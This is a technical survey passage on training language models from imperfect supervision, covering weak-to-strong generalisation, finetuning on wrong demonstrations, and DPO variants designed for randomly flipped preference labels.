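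Even accurate comparisons can raise a model above its demonstrators only if it sometimes produces better answers than theirs. Stiennon and colleagues provide evidence that this can happen. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large trained only on the references, the figure was 43%. A larger model trained on comparisons was still preferred about 65% of the time after the researchers adjusted for length. However, Reddit users had written the references for their own posts, so these results don't show whether the model would surpass demonstrations written by the labellers. People also judged the final summaries, and any bias they shared with the people who supplied the training comparisons would have raised the scores of the models trained on those comparisons.

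### Checking an answer that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested how well people judge answers in unfamiliar fields when they know the model is usually right. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban, and each had two possible answers.

Their first study had 192 participants, who each answered four questions, discussed them with an OpenAI model and then revised their answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have achieved by always copying the model's direct answers. Where the model's direct answer was wrong, participants were right in 72 of 192 cases, fewer than the half expected from guessing. In 20 of those 72, the model had argued for the correct answer during the conversation.

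Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

The second study gave people more time and outside sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. Participants stated how confident they were in each option, read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. On questions where GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after their research, even in the group that earned $15 for each correct answer.

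Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who confirmed a few true statements in GPT-4's reasoning may have taken them as support for its conclusion. The questions may also have been too hard to settle by searching, since ten people who researched them without seeing GPT-4's answer also averaged 73%. Participants could tell good answers from bad to some extent, because they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong.

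These were judgements of a single model's answer, and people might do better when comparing two answers without knowing which one the model favours. Where the bias does operate, it leads people to approve the model's mistakes, so the wrong labels fall on questions that the model already gets wrong. A vote would not remove these systematic errors, because everyone who sees the same persuasive answer is pushed in the same direction.

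### Simulating a weak supervisor

To study weak supervision, researchers have to produce labels with errors in them, and their method determines which kind of error they study.

| Method | Errors it produces | Main difference from ordinary human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a fixed share of good labels | Random | No shared biases, and close pairs are no more error-prone than easy ones |
| Use a small or less capable model as the labeller | Largely systematic | The errors reflect the model's own gaps and preferences |
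| Use people with little time or knowledge | Both | The errors are human, but vary with the people, their pay and the instructions |

Random label flipping is the easiest kind of noise to control, because a researcher who flips 25% of the labels knows the error rate exactly and can vary it while keeping everything else the same. The flips don't depend on any feature of the answers, so the correct answer is still labelled as better most of the time on every kind of pair. Researchers have to add a pattern deliberately to imitate biased labellers. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which evaluates a statistical test for model judges, gives simulated labellers personal leanings towards certain labels and, in another version, gives several labellers the same leaning.

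Ye and colleagues used small language models as labellers partly because models make systematic mistakes on their own. But these mistakes may differ from the ones people make. The model judges in *AlpacaFarm* preferred long answers and lists, as people did, but they also favoured whichever answer came first and answers written by the same model as the judge. The researchers could randomise the order, but they acknowledged that they might have missed other biases.

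*AlpacaFarm* simulated 13 labellers using three OpenAI models with varied prompts, then replaced half of their labels with coin tosses, which flips a quarter of the labels on average. Continued training eventually led to overoptimisation with both this noisy pool and human labellers. It did not with a single GPT-4 labeller, although GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. GPT-4's labels varied far less, and developers relying on a simulation based on it would have greatly overestimated how long they could safely train.

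Training on the noisy pool's labels followed the same course as training on human labels but produced a worse model. Human evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained with PPO on human labels to those of a fixed OpenAI model 55% of the time. They preferred the answers of the model trained on GPT-4's labels 50% of the time, compared with 43% for the model trained on the noisy pool's labels and 44% for the model trained with SFT alone. Human labels varied more than GPT-4's but still gave the best result, perhaps because the evaluators shared the labellers' tastes. *AlpacaFarm* cannot separate those tastes from mistakes because it defines the human majority as unbiased.

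Hurried people would presumably make both kinds of error, guessing on some pairs and relying on length, tone or the model's reputation on others. The participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study, who spent about seven minutes on each question, come close to being this hurried. Because the researchers knew the correct answers, they could see that the mistakes clustered where the model was wrong. They could not have distinguished that pattern from good judgement using agreement figures alone.

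## Supervised finetuning on flawed demonstrations

A stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels often becomes more accurate than that supervisor, a result known as weak-to-strong generalisation. Ye and colleagues found that SFT on flawed demonstrations still works to a degree, which fits this pattern.

The SFT loss allows for this. Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions and gets a random 30% of them wrong. The student, as researchers call the model in training, has no way to predict which labels are wrong. If it gives the correct answer a probability of $p$, its average loss on new questions is

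$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. A student that always gives its more probable answer is then right every time, although only 70% of its labels were. If it instead samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, it is right 70% of the time.

Now suppose the supervisor errs systematically, mislabeling exactly the questions that contain a negation. A student that learns this pattern can predict every label, which cuts its average loss from 0.61 to zero, but its accuracy falls to the supervisor's 70%.

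In the first case, the student had to be able already to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so that the labels only had to indicate which distinction to report. The errors in the labels also had to be too irregular for the student to learn.

### The original experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used a small pretrained model in place of the human supervisor. They finetuned this model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then finetuned a larger pretrained model on those labels. For comparison, they finetuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels and called its performance the strong ceiling. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining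 computation as the smallest.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which EleutherAI, an AI research group, writes as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

PGR is 0 when the student performs no better than its supervisor and 1 when it matches the ceiling.

In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), for example, the supervisor, OLMo2-1B, averaged 43.1% on five multiple-choice tests. The larger OLMo2-13B averaged 74.7% after finetuning on the supervisor's labels and 81.2% after finetuning on correct ones. The PGR is $(74.7-43.1)/(81.2-43.1)$, or 0.83.

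That figure is misleading because OLMo2-13B had averaged 73.8% before any finetuning. Finetuning on weak labels added 0.9 points, only 12% of the 7.4 points gained with correct labels. A high PGR may mean only that the student was already much better than its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues tested three kinds of task, with these results for ordinary finetuning on weak labels:

| Task | PGR | Effect of a larger student |
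|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, each with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles, in which the model must find the best move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when student and supervisor are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Little benefit |

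Reward models learn from comparisons, so the contrast between the language tasks and reward modelling suggests that a weak supervisor's comparisons may be harder to generalise from than its short answers. But the tasks differed in much more than the form of the label, and the researchers never used the reward models to train a chatbot. They list the cause of the gap as an open question.

Finetuning the student on the text of the chatbot conversations, without the preference labels, raised the PGR for reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping training at the best point raised it further, to between 30% and 40%. However, finding that point required correct labels, which a real weak supervisor would not have.

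### Knowledge that the labels only point to

Burns and colleagues propose that weak labels work by elicitation, in the sense that Lambert describes. They tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the pretrained model and 78% on a model that had first been finetuned on weak labels. Finetuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. Finetuning on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's activations.

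Pretraining may have made this too easy, because the models had probably read questions similar to those in the language tasks, with their answers. The researchers therefore used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a stronger model that had learned from images without labels. The PGR was still around 50%, so the student does not need to have seen the task's labels before. It does need some relevant knowledge, and a weak supervisor's labels are a poor substitute.

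*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model that must find one direction in a very high-dimensional space. In this setting, a student without pretraining, which starts from random parameters, fails to find the direction even when all the labels are correct. Pretraining helps by placing the student close enough to the right direction for training to move it closer.

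Let $w$ be the student's parameters and $w^*$ the correct ones. Within this region, the researchers prove that

$$\langle \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}}(w),\, w - w^*\rangle \;\geq\; \mu\,\|w-w^*\|^2 - \phi\,\|w-w^*\|.$$

When the left side is positive, a small training step on the weak labels moves the student towards the correct parameters $w^*$. Here $\mu$ reflects how strongly correct labels would pull the student there, and $\phi$ limits how far the supervisor's errors can shift the average update. The right side is positive only while the student's distance from $w^*$ exceeds $\phi/\mu$, so improvement is guaranteed only until the student gets that close. More labels from the same supervisor do not shrink this distance, because $\phi$ describes the supervisor's bias averaged over all the data.

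Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) from two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. They report that early checkpoints failed to surpass their supervisors and that the ability to do so appeared as pretraining progressed. These results are better evidence about real language models than the proof, which assumes artificial data.

A second proof, in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026), concerns small two-layer neural networks. In its setting, pretraining has narrowed the search for a useful feature to a small, $s$-dimensional part of the $d$-dimensional input space, but has not found the feature. Training on a weak model's outputs then finds it with a number of examples that grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$ and does not depend on $d$. The proof does not guarantee that the student's error will be smaller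 than the weak model's, so it explains how weak labels can bring out a skill but not how a student outperforms its supervisor. Awano and Suzuki confirmed their results only on synthetic data.

### Errors that are too irregular to learn

The second proposed mechanism is that the student fails to learn the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues tested this directly on a set of science questions, using simple classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could copy it perfectly, and the student barely improved on it. In another, they randomly flipped correct labels until the labels were as accurate as that supervisor's. The student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

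They also combined random and systematic errors by randomly flipping some labels from a supervisor the student could copy. The student reached roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, so training removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

The most extreme test again used language models, and added a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak supervisor's verdict on whether the answer was correct. The student could then match the supervisor's labels by copying that verdict. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, so the student lost almost all of its advantage over the supervisor.

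The errors of real weak models lie between these extremes. On reward modelling, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning the supervisor's patterns of error. On the language tasks, stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points.

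Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. The researchers took advantage of this by adding a loss term that reinforces the student's confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped much less when the prompt included the supervisor's label.

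SFT may work less well with human supervisors than these results suggest. Pretraining teaches a model a great deal about what people write, including their mistakes, but it does not teach the model to predict a smaller model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easy for future models to imitate, in which case SFT would reproduce them.

### Choosing which labels and supervisors to use

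If systematic errors do most of the harm, removing wrong labels before training should help. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network, which they call a trust function, to predict whether a weak model's answer is correct from the model's internal state at the end of the answer. They trained it on a related dataset with known correct answers, then used it to select the labels for the new task.

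For the multiple-choice tests, they trained the predictor on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and finetuned students on the most trusted answers to other question sets. The weak model Qwen3-0.6B averaged 52.6% on those tests, but 98% of its selected answers were correct. The table gives the average scores of the largest student in each family.

| Training of the student | OLMo2-13B, supervised by OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-14B, supervised by Qwen3-0.6B |
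|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Labels on which two weak models agreed | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Even random weak labels improved both students. The Qwen student gained almost as much from them as from correct labels, while the OLMo student gained very little. How much SFT on a supervisor's labels helps therefore depends on more than the supervisor's accuracy.

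Selecting labels on which two models agreed helped OLMo less than the trust function did, and it made the Qwen student slightly worse than random selection did. This method cannot filter out errors that both models make. The trust function worked on new datasets of the same kind but was less reliable when the task changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also requires correct answers to some related questions, which may not exist in a field where no one can check the work.

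A developer with several possible supervisors faces a similar choice. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one for students that learn a linear function of their labels. Such a student reproduces the supervisor's errors that form patterns it can represent, and filters out the rest.

In one example, weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This would happen if the student had an unavoidable error of 2 and the supervisor's error had two parts, 1 and 4. The student's total error would be 3 if it inherited only the smaller part and 6 if it inherited only the larger. A student may therefore do better with a less accurate supervisor whose errors it cannot learn than with a more accurate one whose errors it can learn.

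Unlabelled data cannot always determine the best way to weight the supervisors. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same supervisor labels and the same student behaviour but different correct answers, and therefore different best weightings. A limited number of correct labels can resolve the ambiguity. The theory covers linear students trained with squared loss, so it does not directly describe finetuning a whole language model, though the experiments with copyable errors are consistent with it.

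### Training on wrong answers

Two studies of deliberately wrong demonstrations seem to conflict. In one, a model improved at logic puzzles after training only on wrong answers. In the other, GPT-4o reportedly became much worse when 10% to 25% of the answers in its training data were wrong.

The puzzles come from *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Each puzzle describes several people, each of whom either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model must work out from their statements who is which. An answer is correct only if it identifies everyone correctly. The researchers trained models on answers without reasoning, usually with 1,000 puzzles for each number of people. They made an answer wrong by reversing the identity of at least one randomly chosen person.

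After training on these answers alone, Llama3-8B became more accurate on new puzzles. It improved gradually over many passes through the data, which suggests that it learned more than the answer format. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the parts of each answer that were still right.

In a puzzle with five people, the researchers reversed three identities on average, so a typical answer was right about only two people. The labels were more reliable about relations, since they were right about whether two people were of the same kind for 60% of pairs. A model could learn these relations and still need something else, such as its pretraining or the worked example in the test prompt, to determine who was telling the truth.

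GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model, did not improve when every answer was wrong, and it became worse at puzzles with fewer people. It improved when at most half the answers were wrong. The frequency of each answer may explain the difference. When all the answers to five-person puzzles are wrong, the most common one reverses everybody and appears 20% of the time, while the correct answer never appears. When half are wrong, the correct answer appears 50% of the time and the complete reversal 10%. A student that learned these frequencies accurately would do badly in the first case and well in the second.

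Wrong reasoning did less damage than wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini improved even when every demonstration had one incorrect step or had its steps in random order, as long as the final answer was correct. It learned more slowly than it did from sound reasoning, and shuffling the steps did more harm than making one incorrect.

The claim of sharp damage comes from Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*. They finetuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, and varied the share of wrong answers from 10% to 90%. A language model graded the finetuned models' answers to 100 new questions in each field. In the abstract, they report that 10% to 25% of incorrect data "dramatically" degraded performance, but in the results section they call the effect of the same amounts "insignificant". The detailed figures for obviously wrong training answers mostly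 support the results section.

| Wrong answers in training | Poor or dangerous: coding | Poor or dangerous: finance | Poor or dangerous: health | Poor or dangerous: law | Excellent: finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 | 6 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 | 2 |

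Serious failures became common only when most of the training answers were wrong. The number of excellent answers about finance collapsed when 10% of the training answers were wrong, but it was no lower at 50%. This suggests that something other than the errors caused the drop, perhaps because even the correct training answers were plainer or less complete than GPT-4o's own. The study cannot test this, because it compares its models with the original GPT-4o rather than with a model finetuned entirely on correct answers. Some of its other figures are plainly faulty, including alignment scores of zero for models whose answers the grader almost always rated good or excellent.

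The two studies therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. In both, models coped with a minority of wrong answers, and the stronger models did badly when all or nearly all the answers were wrong. Llama3-8B, the exception, had much to gain because it started out weak at the puzzles, whereas GPT-4o already answered at least 96% of the questions in each field acceptably and could hardly improve. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini on the same puzzles also suggests that the starting model matters, although Llama3-8B went through the data up to 50 times and GPT-4o-mini far fewer times.

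The errors also differed in that careless advice has a pattern a model can apply elsewhere, while reversing random identities leaves no simple rule to learn except the tendency to reverse. When 90% of the finance answers were obviously wrong, the grader rated 22.5% of the model's answers to questions unrelated to finance as harmful, compared with 38.9% when the errors were subtle. One finetuned model recommended pouring water on burning oil.

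### Why errors return on the training prompts

A finetuned model is more likely to repeat a wrong label on the prompt it was trained on than on a new prompt. It can learn a systematic error as a rule and apply it to both training prompts and new ones. No rule predicts a random error, so the model can reproduce it only by memorising the label for that particular prompt.

Repeated passes through the data push the model to memorise random errors, because once it has learned the general patterns, these are the labels that differ most from its predictions. In the earlier example with 30% random errors, a student that memorised every label would be wrong on 30% of its training questions, even if it answered most new ones correctly.

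Xie and colleagues measured memorisation as the share of all puzzles that a finetuned model solved in their original form but not after a small change. This share reached about 50% on training puzzles with eight people, and it was generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones. Accuracy on new puzzles rose at the same time, so the models were learning to reason as well as memorising.

These tests used correct answers, so they are only indirect evidence about wrong ones. But they suggest that a developer who wants a finetuned model to find mistakes in the demonstrations should have it answer prompts it wasn't trained on.

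### When preference optimisation starts from a noisy model

Errors that survive SFT also affect preference optimisation, because the SFT model normally becomes the reference model. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, isolated this effect using IMDB film reviews and GPT-2-large, already an old model at the time. Training aimed to make the model's reviews more positive, as scored by a separate classifier. The researchers lowered the quality of the SFT data by mixing in text from the original GPT-2-large, and left the DPO comparisons unchanged.

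With a $\beta$ of 0.1, DPO on clean comparisons still gave significantly better results after SFT on the good data than after SFT on the poor data.

The penalised objective suggests why. Suppose the reference model writes a good answer 20% of the time after clean SFT but only 2% of the time after noisy SFT, and the reward for a good answer exceeds that for a bad one by $2\beta$. At its optimum, preference optimisation multiplies the odds of a good answer by 7.4, which raises the probability to 65% after clean SFT but only 13% after noisy SFT. Halving $\beta$ while keeping the rewards fixed raises the probability after noisy SFT to 53%.

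Wu and colleagues found the same tendency. When all the SFT data was low quality, a $\beta$ of 0.01 worked better than 0.1. In a second experiment, they included answers that people had rejected among the demonstrations, and the best $\beta$ fell as the share of these answers rose.

The noise in the IMDB experiment was low-quality text rather than incorrect answers, so it resembles the work of a careless demonstrator more than that of a mistaken one. The comparisons were also reliable, so a small $\beta$ carried less risk than it would with comparisons from a weak supervisor.

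## Preference optimisation when some comparisons are flipped at random

Comparisons also contain mistakes, which are easiest to analyse when they are random, with every label having the same probability $e$ of favouring the wrong answer. In this section, $e$ always means this flip rate, not the base of natural logarithms. As long as $e$ is below one half, flips weaken the signal in the comparisons without reversing it.

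### How much signal is left

Score a comparison +1 if its label favours the better answer and −1 if it favours the worse one. Without mistakes the average score is 1. With a flip rate of $e$ it is

$$(1-e)\cdot 1 + e\cdot(-1) = 1-2e.$$

At $e = 0.2$ the average is 0.6, so the labels still favour the better answers, but only 60% as strongly as they would with no flips. At $e = 0.5$ the labels contain no information, and above that they favour the worse answers.

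More comparisons can make up for a weaker signal. The random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a signal 0.6 times as strong needs about $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8, times as many comparisons for the same precision. This approximation assumes that flips don't change the random variation of a single label. That is nearly true only when clean labels would also be divided fairly evenly, as they are for answers close in quality.

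*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor, $1/(1-2e)^2$, for a version of DPO that corrects for flips. The result compares upper bounds on the error of a simplified model, so it doesn't measure the effect of flips on a real language model either.

| Flip rate | Signal left | Comparisons needed (approximate) | Labels favouring the better answer, if 90% of clean labels would |
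|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times as many | 82% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 74% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times | 66% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 58% |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times | 54% |

If labellers' mistakes were random and independent, two labellers would agree on a fraction $(1-e)^2+e^2$ of comparisons, so a developer could estimate the flip rate $e$ from how often they agree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 73% of the time, which would imply a flip rate of 16% and a need for about 2.2 times as many comparisons as with error-free labels.

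When a researcher adds flips to data that already contains random errors, the factors multiply. Adding 20% flips to a dataset with 25% wrong labels reduces the signal from 0.5 to 0.3. Many of the experiments below use public datasets whose original error rate is unknown. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates above 25% for one of them, HH-RLHF.

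### What flips do to DPO

In a DPO update, a correct label pushes the model towards the better answer with weight $w$, the probability that its implicit rewards assign to the worse one, and a flipped label pushes it away with weight $1-w$. The average push is

$$(1-e)\,w - e\,(1-w) = w-e.$$

At the start of training, $w$ is one half, and the push is $1-2e$ times what it would be with clean labels. As the model learns, $w$ falls and the flips cancel a larger share of the push, until the push reaches zero at $w = e$. In the earlier multiplication example, where $w$ had fallen to 0.2, a flip rate of 20% would stop training.

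Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove a general version for a model that fits the noisy labels perfectly. If clean labels would favour an answer with probability $P^*$, the model learns the probability

$$P_e = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\big(P^*-\tfrac12\big).$$

Random flips weaken the model's preference for the better answer but don't reverse it. At $e = 0.2$, a 90% preference becomes 74%, and the difference in implicit reward falls from 2.2 to 1.0. With $\beta$ unchanged, random flips would therefore leave the DPO model closer to the SFT model and its errors, even with unlimited data.

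### Losses designed for flipped labels

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It treats each label as probably but not certainly right. Let $\ell$ be the DPO loss for the label as given and $\ell'$ the loss for the opposite label. The cDPO loss is

$$(1-e)\,\ell + e\,\ell'.$$

The second term keeps the model from putting too much confidence in any one label. But the flips in the labels already weaken the signal by a factor of $1-2e$, and cDPO weakens it by the same factor again, for a total of $(1-2e)^2$. At $e=0.2$, a model trained on a pair whose clean label is always the same would settle at 68% confidence in the better answer, compared with 80% under ordinary DPO.

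Robust DPO (rDPO), the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell - e\,\ell'}{1-2e}, \qquad\text{which at } e=0.2 \text{ is}\qquad 1.33\,\ell - 0.33\,\ell'.$$

In the multiplication example, the correction changes the loss from 0.22 to −0.24 for the correct label and from 1.61 to 2.07 for the flipped one. If 80% of the labels are correct, the corrected losses average 0.22, the loss DPO would have on clean labels, but the correction cannot identify which labels are wrong.

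Identity preference optimisation (IPO) does not use $e$ at all. It also drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\big(\beta\,[s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)] - \tfrac12\big)^2.$$

This gives the difference between the implicit rewards a fixed target of 0.5, so training does not keep increasing the difference on a mistaken label. Flipped labels still shrink the difference that minimises the loss, from 0.5 to 0.3 when 20% of the labels are flipped.

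Robust preference optimisation (ROPO), from Liang and colleagues, adds a term to DPO that reduces the update when the model strongly favours the answer labelled worse. ROPO also discards the comparisons with the highest loss, usually 20% of them. To make up for the discarded comparisons, it generates new answers and treats them as worse than the original ones. It needs no estimate of $e$, but the developer has to choose how much to discard. Used alone, the added term would train the model to treat a 51% preference as a certainty, erasing real disagreement between people. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly for that reason.

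The table compares the updates at the point where flips have brought DPO to a stop, with $w$ and $e$ both at 0.2.

| Loss | Weight if the label is right | Weight if it is flipped | Average push towards the better answer | Needs a value for $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.20 | none | 0.20 | No |
| DPO | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | No |
| cDPO | 0 | 0.60 | −0.12 | Yes |
| rDPO | 0.53 | 1.13 | 0.20 | Yes |
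| ROPO, before discarding any data | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.33 | No |

rDPO depends most heavily on the estimate of $e$. If the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 10%, the result is the same as ordinary DPO with 12.5% flips. If the developer assumes 30%, the average push never reaches zero, and the model exaggerates the preference without limit. Even with the right rate, rDPO pushes harder than DPO on every flipped label. The correction works by averaging over many comparisons, so a model that makes repeated passes through a small dataset could memorise the flips instead.

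In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose $e$ by trying several values and measuring accuracy on held-out comparisons. Those comparisons contain flips too, but random flips lower measured accuracy without changing the ranking of the models. At a flip rate of 20%, a model that is right 90% of the time will appear 74% accurate, and one that is right 80% of the time will appear 68% accurate.

### What random flips cost in practice

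Gao, Alon and Metzler reported in 2024 that 10% more noise could lower DPO's win rate by 30%, according to Liang and colleagues, who found smaller losses in their own tests. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three public datasets, two for dialogue and one for summaries of Reddit posts, and flipped 20% or 40% of the labels. GPT-4 compared the trained models' outputs with answers from an older OpenAI model or with reference summaries. The table shows the win rates averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset.

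| Method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.3% | 59.3% | 55.3% |
| IPO | 64.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| cDPO | 59.9% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| rDPO | 63.4% | 60.5% | 59.0% |
| ROPO | 74.9% | 74.1% | 73.0% |

The effect on DPO varied widely. With 40% of the labels flipped, its win rate fell by 4 points for Mistral on one dialogue dataset and by 22 points for Llama on the summaries. On the summaries, DPO models trained with flipped labels generally did worse after the second and third passes through the data than after the first, as one would expect if they were memorising the flipped labels.

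Liang and colleagues conclude that rDPO does not reliably reduce the damage from flipped comparisons. On average, though, rDPO lost 4 points at the highest flip rate while DPO lost 10, so it made the models less sensitive to noise. Without added flips, rDPO scored 2 points lower than DPO, which makes it a poor choice for data that is already clean.

ROPO's advantage is harder to interpret, because it was almost 10 points ahead of DPO even without added flips. Liang and colleagues attribute this lead to errors already in the datasets, but the new answers that ROPO generates may also have helped. In a test of ROPO's separate parts, using Mistral on one dialogue dataset, the modified loss alone scored 1.4 points below DPO without added flips and 3.7 points above it with 40% added flips. At least on that dataset, most of ROPO's resistance to noise came from the loss.

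The strongest results for rDPO come from the controlled experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues. They trained GPT-2-large on the film-review task that Wu and colleagues also used, kept only pairs of reviews that clearly differed in how positive they were, and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, a separate classifier gave rDPO's reviews an average score of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. When trained on the flipped labels, DPO scored 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. These conditions suited rDPO, because the errors were random and the researchers knew the flip rate.

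cDPO also did worse than DPO in *The Paradox of Preference*, a small study by Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024). They trained Zephyr-7B, an openly available chat model, on comparisons labelled by people and on the same kind of data labelled by GPT-4 Turbo. They then scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions for which GPT-4 rates answers out of 10.

| Flipped labels | DPO, GPT-4 Turbo's labels | cDPO, GPT-4 Turbo's labels | DPO, human labels | cDPO, human labels |
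|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.99 | 6.99 | 6.72 | 6.72 |
| 5% | 6.96 | 6.73 | 6.76 | 6.56 |
| 25% | 7.01 | 6.31 | 6.73 | 6.28 |
| 50% | 7.08 | 6.37 | 6.70 | 6.34 |
| 75% | 6.98 | 5.46 | 6.58 | 5.38 |

Devanathan and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for both methods on the human comparisons with 5% of the labels flipped, and DPO still scored higher. However, DPO's scores barely changed even when 75% of the labels were flipped, so that most of them favoured the worse answer. The model had scored 6.75 before any preference optimisation, so clean labels had hardly improved it either. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that DPO tolerates noise, because there was little benefit from clean labels for the noise to remove.

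### Why accuracy can hold up and then collapse

Im and Li help explain why flips do much more damage on some tasks than on others. They measure how often a model correctly ranks the two answers in a new comparison. This accuracy can stay high as flips weaken the signal, because a weaker preference still favours the same answer. It falls once chance variation in the training data is large relative to the remaining signal.

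Their proof covers DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, after a limited number of training steps. This is closer to practice than theories that assume training continues until the loss is as low as possible. In their simplified setting, the prompts fall into two groups with opposite correct answers, and each group forms a cluster in the model's internal representations. If the clusters are far enough apart, the error rate stays close to zero for every flip rate up to

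$$\frac12 - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are and $C$ is a constant. Increasing $N$ from 1,000 to 100,000 brings this limit almost eight times closer to one half. When the clusters are loose, the number of comparisons needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$, the factor from the simple calculation. Nearly the same guarantee holds if labellers make more mistakes on prompts near the boundary between the clusters, where the choice is less clear.

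To test the theory on language models, Im and Li used statements written to reveal tendencies in AI systems, and trained the models to prefer one response to each statement over another. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels, in steps of 5 points, and averaged the results over ten runs. Llama-3.1-8B separated statements about a willingness to make certain kinds of trade much more clearly than statements about a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy on the safety statements began to decline steadily at a lower flip rate than accuracy on the trade statements.

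Results also varied by model, with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B best at separating the statements and resisting flips, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B worst at both. As with SFT, noisy labels work better when the model can already make the distinction they are meant to teach. But ranking two fixed responses is easier than writing a good answer, so these accuracy figures don't measure how flips would affect the text a model writes.

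### Newer methods

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) object in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that methods such as rDPO assume developers know the flip rate, which they rarely do. Their alternative, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimated probability that one answer is better, such as its share of several votes. It then trains on the least favourable probability within a set distance of that estimate, which discourages the model from being confident where the votes are divided. With a single yes-or-no label per comparison, DPO-PRO reduces to ordinary DPO unless the developer first softens the labels.

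They trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback prompts. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 29.8% to 28.2% according to the reward model that had supplied the clean labels, but from 43.8% to 36.2% according to GPT-4o-mini. The measured harm from noise therefore depends on the judge. At 30%, none of the three versions of DPO-PRO beat DPO by either measure. They did better at 60%, but at that rate the labels favoured the worse answers on average, and the right fix would have been to reverse them all.

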